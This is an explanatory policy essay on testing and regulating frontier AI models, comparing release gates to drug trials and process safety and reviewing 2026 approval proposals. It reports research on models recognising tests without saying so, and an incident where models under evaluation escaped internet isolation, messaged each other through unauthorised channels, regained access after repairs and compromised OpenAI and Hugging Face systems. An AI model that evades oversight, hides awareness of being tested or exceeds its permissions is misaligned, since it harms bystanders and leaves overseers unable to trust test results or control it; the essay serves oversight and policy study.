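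*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. Li and colleagues collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and work sessions, then asked each model which kind it was looking at. The score is how often a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real record, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family did best. The results show what models can recognise when asked, but not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

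Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). Yet the share of tests in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer that searched only for such remarks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined distinguished tests from real use.

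How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 45.5% of tests, the measured rate is

1% × (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.55%,

which is too low by a factor of less than two. If it recognises 99%, the measured rate is 0.01%, and the true rate is 100 times as high. On this assumption, recognition at the level of Opus 4.6 would be a nuisance and near-perfect recognition would make the test worthless. The real effect is less tidy. When researchers strengthened or weakened the awareness of being tested inside models, behaviour relevant to safety changed, but the size and direction of the change differed between models.

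People in drug trials also react to being tested, since patients who expect to feel better often do. Sponsors deal with this by blinding, and the equivalent for AI is a test that looks exactly like real use. Li and colleagues' benchmark is in effect a check on this blinding, which works rather poorly.

The car industry offers a closer parallel. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The European Union has since added tests on public roads. AI developers can likewise build tests from real conversations, as OpenAI does. But Li and colleagues found that the style of the model that held the original conversation still affected how much the conversation looked like a test, even after they had a model rewrite the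 last nine messages. Monitoring after release avoids this problem, but by then users are exposed to the harm.

### Harm before release

The FDA's final decision protects patients because a drug in storage does nothing, but an AI model can do damage while it is being tested. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, several models under evaluation got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible. OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards to learn what it could do.

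A gate before public release could not have prevented this, since the model would never have reached it, but an earlier gate might have. In late May, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with others. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant this was. Staff repaired the affected service and resumed the tests, and within days the agents had regained access. Nypro had made a similar mistake at Flixborough when it restarted the plant without knowing why the reactor had cracked.

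A hazard study might also have questioned the test itself. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. A HAZOP team would be likely to ask what the agents would do if a task had no solution.

Process safety has always covered development. OSHA's standard applies to any process with enough of a listed chemical, so a pilot plant can fall under it even if the company never sells the product. Drug regulation also covers part of development, because a sponsor needs permission before the first trial in humans. The best precaution is often to keep the test small. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reproduced T2's runaway reaction with a few grams of material. For an agent, a small test would mean few copies, little computing power and no connection to other systems that it could exploit.

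OpenAI responded with stricter isolation, more monitoring and requirements for a model's behaviour throughout its development. It also delayed some training. The Rupture Brief reports that the company paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said the pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". A developer can therefore stop work long before release, although in this case OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to resume.

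### Bystanders, copies and attackers

Volunteers in a drug trial agree to take part, and the ethics board makes sure they understand the risks. Hugging Face had not consented to being involved in OpenAI's test. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called the breach "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Many other victims of AI, such as people whose voices fraudsters imitate, are not users either, so a trial that follows only users will miss them.

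Vaccines show that drug regulation can take bystanders into account. The oral polio vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can spread to people who never took it and, in rare cases, cause paralysis. Health authorities accept this risk where polio is common because the vaccine prevents far more paralysis than it causes. The United States stopped using it in 2000, when the vaccine was causing almost all polio cases there. Most of the people injured at T2 were members of the public, and process safety has always had to protect neighbours, so it needs even less adjustment.

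A drug also harms patients one at a time, whereas a single flaw in a model can affect every copy at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each run a copy of an agent, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, there will be about one a day, and a 30-day trial with all the companies will reveal about 30. Now suppose instead that the failures have a common trigger, such as a date that the model misreads, which occurs on one day in 10,000. The average is still one failure a day, but all 10,000 copies fail on the same day, about once in 27 years. The same trial has only a 0.3% chance of including that day.

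Chemical engineers call this a common-cause failure. Two safety valves are little better than one if the same deposit can block both, so engineers look for such causes during design. Software companies can also release an update gradually. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers and withdrew it after 78 minutes, by which time it had crashed about 8.5 million computers. A staged release would have limited the damage because the fault appeared immediately, but it would not help with a fault that is triggered years later.

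Attackers are a harder problem for general-purpose models than for drugs. In a drug trial, hardly anyone tries to make the drug do harm. The nearest exception is opioid painkillers. A company that wants to claim that its tablets resist abuse has laboratories try to crush and dissolve them, and asks experienced recreational users how much they like the result. AI developers similarly pay people to attack their models. But users adapt, and some switched to heroin after the maker of OxyContin introduced a harder-to-crush tablet in 2010. A successful attack on a model is also easier to share than a method of abusing tablets, because anyone can copy the text, while every drug user still needs tablets.

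Ordinary hazard studies cover failures and mistakes. Chemical companies assess sabotage separately, and a US programme required high-risk plants to do so from 2007 to 2023. An AI developer needs both kinds of review. The probabilities that engineers multiply to estimate how often an accident will happen mean little for deliberate attacks, because an attacker will look for the one combination of failures that works.

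### Weights that nobody can recall

Merck could take Vioxx off the market, and Anthropic could suspend Claude Fable 5 within a day. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can keep using their copies whatever the developer or a court decides. They can also remove safeguards by training the model further.

A withdrawn drug does not disappear completely either, because its patent describes how to make it. But making a drug is harder than downloading a copy of a model's weights, because it takes equipment, ingredients and skill. The polio vaccine is again a better comparison. In 2016, countries removed one of the three virus types from their routine oral vaccine, but descendants of that vaccine virus kept causing outbreaks for years.

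Process safety offers a more useful answer. Escaped gas cannot be recovered, as at Bhopal, so chemical engineers concentrate on preventing leaks. A developer could likewise make publishing a model's weights a separate gate, after releasing the model through a hosted service. By then it would have months of evidence from real use, and it could still decide not to publish. Hosted use would not show what people could do after removing the safeguards, so the developer would also have to test the model with them removed.

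The same problem affects models that a developer decides not to release. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug usually sits on the shelf and does little harm, while someone might steal the weights of a rejected model. After the July incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model mainly responsible. Rejecting an AI model has to include deciding where to keep it and who can still run it.

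### A new model every few months

A drug may stay on the market for decades, so a trial of several years is worth the wait. But developers release successors to leading AI models within months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that it can take months to plan, run and analyse a study of whether a model helps people do harm. The developer may have replaced the model by the time the results arrive.

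One reply is that developers could rely on earlier trials when a new model differs only slightly from the last, as makers of influenza vaccines do. They change the virus strains nearly every year, and the FDA does not require a new large trial each time because the rest of the product and the manufacturing process stay the same. At present, however, new AI models often differ more than slightly from their predecessors. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Over a six-month study, it would have fallen by 0.011 at the old rate and by 0.078 at the new one. The larger figure is a third of the distance between GPT-3.5 and the level at which OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. Loss is an incomplete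 measure, but Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also reports that the best score on its index of abilities has grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a shortcut. Researchers would use studies of older models to estimate how much each benchmark score contributes to the danger:

predicted danger = b₁ × score₁ + b₂ × score₂ + …

AI developers could then calculate a prediction for a new model from its scores in a few days. They would run a new human study only as a spot check, or when the prediction exceeded a preset threshold. Drug developers similarly use tumour size as a substitute for survival. The formula is least reliable when a new model scores far above all the models used to fit it, which is also when a developer most needs an answer. A sensible rule would require a human study in that case too.

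### Which gates survive?

The differences do not all damage the same gates:

| Difference | Drug trials | Process safety | Could better measurement help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model keeps changing | Results soon stop applying | Management of change still works where one company controls the system | Partly, by comparing versions |
| It has no stated use | No overall benefit to measure | Little affected | For harms that somebody has defined |
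| No equation predicts its abilities | Little affected | Scale-up calculations fail | Yes |
| It may recognise tests | Results may mislead | Results may mislead | Yes, if tests become realistic enough |
| It can do harm before release | The gate before sale comes too late | Reviews already cover development | Little |
| It can harm bystanders, fail in every copy at once and attract attackers | Small trials miss much of this | Covers bystanders and shared causes, but not attackers | Partly |
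| Nobody can recall published weights | Withdrawal fails | Only prevention is left | No |
| Its successor arrives within months | Long trials come too late | Short reviews can keep up | Yes, if forecasts improve |

Four of these differences rule out the full sequence of drug trials but leave most of process safety usable: general-purpose models change constantly, have no stated use, can cause harm before release and are quickly succeeded by new models. A hazard study or change review covers one system at one time, and a team can repeat it in days. A developer can still borrow parts of a drug trial, such as comparison groups and stopping rules, but cannot expect one long trial to settle whether a general-purpose model is safe.

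Scale-up and phase-gate review are weaker for general-purpose models because attackers adapt, published weights cannot be recalled, and models can recognize tests. Better measurement could make test recognition a much less serious problem and improve forecasts of what a larger model will be able to do, but it would not solve the other two problems.

These problems are worst in combination. A developer that can withdraw a model can tolerate somewhat unreliable tests, but an irreversible release requires reliable ones. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that recognises tests, it can neither withdraw the model nor rely on the test results, so that decision should require the strongest evidence.

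## Should a regulator have to approve AI models before release?

A developer that wants to publish a model's weights usually decides for itself whether the evidence is strong enough. Under approval regulation, it would first have to convince a regulator. US law has required this of drug companies since 1962. In 2026 several researchers, officials and AI developers proposed something similar for the most powerful AI models.

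### How does a veto change what companies test?

Carpenter and Ezell explain that approval regulation requires tests and lets the regulator veto the next step. Many rules do only one of these. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report certain test results but did not let the government block a release because of them.

The veto makes companies test more because the regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would need to convince itself. Suppose a product has a 20% chance of being harmful. The company earns $100 million if the product is safe and loses $50 million if it is harmful, while other people bear the rest of the damage. For $10 million, the company can run a test that every safe product passes and that catches 80% of harmful ones. If it skips the test, its expected profit is

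0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = $70 million.

If it runs the test, the chance of releasing a harmful product falls to 4%, and the expected profit is

0.8 × 100 − 0.04 × 50 − 10 = $68 million.

So the company skips the test. Suppose a regulator refuses any product with more than a 5% chance of being harmful. A product that passes the test has a 0.04 / 0.84, or about 4.8%, chance of being harmful, which is under the limit. The company will pay for the test, because $68 million is better than nothing. Four out of five harmful products no longer reach the market, even though the regulator may never have to refuse one.

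Carpenter and Ezell describe a second incentive. Drug companies earn more from their newest drugs than from older ones, so even a very profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. This incentive might be stronger for AI developers, because they replace their leading models within months.

The AI Now Institute values the FDA mainly for the information it makes companies produce. The agency publishes its own analysis of a drug, which sometimes contradicts the company's, and doctors and insurers then act as a second check. Few people play that role for AI. An employer or a bank may use an AI system on people who do not know about it and could not object if they did. The institute also wants developers to measure and show a system's benefits, so that a regulator can weigh them against its harms.

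### Which conditions were missing in 2024?

Carpenter and Ezell argue that approval works for drugs because the industry meets certain conditions. In 2024 they found that frontier AI did not meet those conditions well, though some of the gaps have since narrowed.

| Condition | Drugs | AI in 2024 | Change by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | One molecule | Many parties can modify a model | Little |
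| Identifiable companies | Every application has a sponsor | The leading developers were known but disclosed far less than banks do | California and the EU have placed duties on the largest developers |
| Measurable risks | Known harms, such as liver damage, and large samples | No established indicators of catastrophic risk | Better evidence on hacking, but models recognise more tests |
| Visible testing | Companies register drugs before human trials | Developers kept many tests to themselves | Outside evaluators work inside Anthropic |
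| Visible development | Companies can hardly sell a new drug unnoticed | Developers could train or use a model without telling anyone | Large developers must report to California on internal use |
| Enforceable rules | Regulators can stop trials and sales | Developers could work in countries with weaker rules | The US government has forced a company to withdraw hosted models |

Carpenter and Ezell thought the two greatest obstacles were the difficulty of enforcing the rules and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Enforcement has become easier against the few companies that run the leading models on their own computers, but the lack of indicators remains a serious problem for biological weapons and loss of control.

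Outsiders can now see more of what happens during development, at least at Anthropic. In October the company agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A month later METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). A regulator would want to know this before deciding how often to test. But the assessment was voluntary, and a company with something to hide probably would not invite evaluators in.

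Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval for AI models, since drug regulation also developed in steps. The 1906 US drug law let the government inspect and remove products only after they were on sale. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving AI models, describes how an accident in 1937 changed this. A company had checked a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. In 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Carpenter and Ezell see a danger in learning about AI through accidents, because the worst ones may be hard to recover from.

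### Approval before training and before release

*Certified Safe* would have developers get permission twice. Any model whose planned training exceeds a threshold of computing power would go through these steps:

1. **Before training**, the developer describes the model, estimates how its abilities will grow, and shows that the agreed safety and security measures are in place. The regulator decides whether training may begin.
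2. **During training**, the regulator monitors the work and lists the requirements for release. The developer plans an experiment for each requirement.
3. **After training**, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. **Before release**, if the model has met every requirement, the regulator issues a card with the conditions of use and the safeguards that the developer must maintain.

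The proposal also recommends estimating the model's abilities at points during training. If they grow much faster than the developer predicted, the regulator has a reason to intervene even before the model becomes dangerous. A chemical company likewise has reason for concern when a pilot plant runs hotter than its engineers calculated.

*Certified Safe* lists several obstacles to this plan. A developer might secretly use an uncertified model internally. Nobody yet has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe, or reliable experiments to test them. Carpenter and Ezell found much the same gaps, so dividing approval into steps doesn't close them.

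The model for this process is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft. *Certified Safe* points out that American commercial aviation, with over ten million flights a year, had only two deaths from 2010 until the report appeared. But that figure leaves out the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees. Boeing had not told the officials responsible for pilot training that it had made part of the flight-control software more powerful. An AI regulator would also depend heavily on the developer's experts, and would judge software that changes more often.

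Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also takes the FAA as a model. In June, he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei would limit this power to the four dangers, and he calls for protection against political favouritism.

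Anthropic previously asked only for transparency. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear, so detailed rules might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview convinced the company that binding rules were now justified.

Under *Certified Safe*, a developer could not release a model until the regulator approved it. Anthropic's June proposal seems to allow release unless the government objects. Before 1962, American drug law also allowed a product to be sold unless the FDA objected. The difference matters most when a regulator is short of staff, because under the weaker rule a model can be released without anyone having examined it properly.

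OpenAI's proposal, also from June, includes outside evaluation but no power to block a release. The evaluation would give the public more information, and a company could lose customers after a bad report. But in the earlier example, a company that faced no veto would still earn $2 million more by skipping the test. Even if the law made it pay for the test, it could still release the product after a bad result.

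### What did the US government do in 2026?

In May, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, compared checking AI models before release with approving drugs. The executive order that followed in June was much weaker. It ruled out any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. By contrast, the FDA has 30 days to review a first human trial before it begins, and can stop it.

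On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October the legal publication Lawfare described the result as a de facto licensing system. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about its testing framework.

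In Carpenter and Ezell's terms, the government was using a veto without publishing the tests that went with it. Such a veto can stop a dangerous model, but it gives developers little help in preparing a safe one, because they don't know which experiments to run or what result would be good enough. A drug company can settle both with the FDA beforehand.

The White House then turned back to self-regulation. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

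A week later the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*). He had just attended a closed briefing for US senators where the idea came up, according to *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Hinton does not think that AI development can or should stop, but he wants developers to prove that a model is safe instead of leaving the public to discover that it isn't. He guessed that there might be only a year or two before the situation becomes much worse. Congress often takes longer than that to pass a law, and the FDA took far longer to develop its methods.

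### The November proposal and the waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* than in June. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, developers at or near the frontier would have to assess the risks each time they began training a model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block internal training as well as releases. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank supervisors work inside banks. If a model's abilities passed a set threshold without matching gains in safety and security, the developer could not train it further or deploy it.

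Amodei also proposed a waiting period before a developer may use a much more capable model to improve the next one. He suggested a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security work.

The effect of such a wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the next model would take 180 days to build with the old model's help. If the new model makes the work s times as fast, and researchers must wait w days before using it, they need

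w + (180 − w) / s days.

| Speed of research with the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 120 days | 125 days | 150 days |
| 20 times as fast | 9 days | 22 days | 95 days |

At present-day speeds, Anthropic's 14-day wait would set it back by less than a week. But if AI could do nearly all the research, the wait would set a minimum time between generations, giving people at least 14 days to examine a model before it helped build its successor. That would probably be too short, since a study of how a model affects people can take months.

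A waiting period would become a safety gate if evaluators had to report during it and someone could extend it. By itself, it ends on a fixed date whatever anyone has found. Anthropic has shown that it can impose an extendable wait on itself. It postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January, and said it would wait longer if its security was still not good enough. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

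### What do the critics say?

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some of the objections apply to any form of approval.

Delay is the most obvious drawback of requiring approval. A 90-day review would be longer than the 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the successor could be ready before the regulator had finished reviewing the original. People would also wait longer for a model's benefits, including fixes for faults in the version they were already using. Amodei makes a similar complaint about drugs, which typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and wants drug agencies to prepare for faster approval of treatments found with AI. A regulator could reduce the delay by starting its review during training, as *Certified Safe* proposes, and by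 letting urgent safety fixes take effect immediately.

Approval can also protect large companies from competition. Hinton says that a drug company may need to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026). If approval of an AI model cost only $50 million, it would add 5% to the cost of a billion-dollar training run but 50% to the cost of a $100 million run. A computing threshold exempts small developers, but it becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model that just reaches the threshold today would take only an eighth as much in three years. The regulator would then have to lower the threshold, which would subject more small companies to approval, or allow dangerous models to be released without it.

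A national rule leaves out many foreign and open models. The United States can stop a foreign company from selling access to a model there, but it can hardly stop people from using weights they have already downloaded. If American companies have to wait and others don't, they may also lose their lead over China, which Amodei says is rarely more than six to twelve months. A review before release need not delay the next model, because the developer can keep training in the meantime. Having to wait before using a model for research does delay the next one, and the delays add up. In the example above, a 90-day wait delays each generation by 30 days when the model makes research 1.5 times as fast. A six-month lead would disappear after six generations if rivals didn't wait and otherwise kept the same pace.

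This is a good argument for international rules, but a weaker one against having any rules at all. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once had laxer drug rules than the United States and then moved towards the American standard, the opposite of a race to the bottom. In October, Hinton, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and 400 other scientists called for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). No such body exists yet, and a country that expects to benefit from weaker rules could refuse to join.

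The regulator may also end up serving the companies it regulates. It needs their data and probably their former employees, and the companies may understand the tests better than the regulator's own staff do. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Anthropic, which wants everyone to slow down, is winning the race. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". A company's self-interest is a good reason for somebody else to write the tests and set the thresholds, even though it does not make the company's proposal wrong.

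A government can misuse a veto too. Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" for Trump's supporters, and it was his company's models that the Commerce Department restricted in June. The decision may not have been political, but outsiders can't check without published criteria. A fairer regulator would publish its standards and its reasons for each refusal, set deadlines, and let companies appeal to a court.

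### Should the company hold the gate?

US process safety rules let a company decide whether to start a plant, but OSHA can inspect the plant and penalise the company if it has not done the required work. A similar law for AI could require each developer to name someone who can refuse a release and is not responsible for the launch date. Inspectors would check that this person had seen the evidence, that staff had followed up on warnings, and that nobody had overruled a refusal without recording why.

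Such a law would cover much that approval before release would miss. Inspectors could look at internal deployment, changes to prompts and tools, and models the developer never planned to release, like the one mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An inspector with access to those warnings could have asked what the company had done about them. Developers also would not have to wait for an agency's approval before every update.

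But inspection often comes too late. Bayer's plant was still not tracking the recommendations of its hazard analyses properly two years after OSHA had cited it for this. Penalties also have to be large enough to matter. Suppose a company can earn $100 million by skipping a review, and inspectors discover one such case in ten. The penalty would have to exceed

100 / 0.1 = $1,000 million

to make skipping the review unprofitable. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Civil liability can add to the deterrent, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that complying with an AI law should not protect companies from lawsuits. A court can award damages only after the harm, though, and a company may be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

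Inspectors would also need enough staff and access. Carpenter and Ezell report that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators follow hundreds or thousands of indicators for each bank every quarter. There are far fewer large AI developers than American banks, so AI would need far fewer inspectors. But the inspectors would have to understand models that even the developers do not fully understand.

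Britain combines the two approaches for offshore oil and gas. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government began requiring each operator to write a safety case and get the regulator to accept it before running an installation. The operator still does the analysis and manages the hazards every day. Google DeepMind already prepares safety cases for some internal uses of its models and reviews them itself. A law could require a regulator to accept the most serious of these and leave routine updates to the company and its inspectors. Publishing a powerful model's weights would require the regulator's acceptance, because a later inspection could not undo it.
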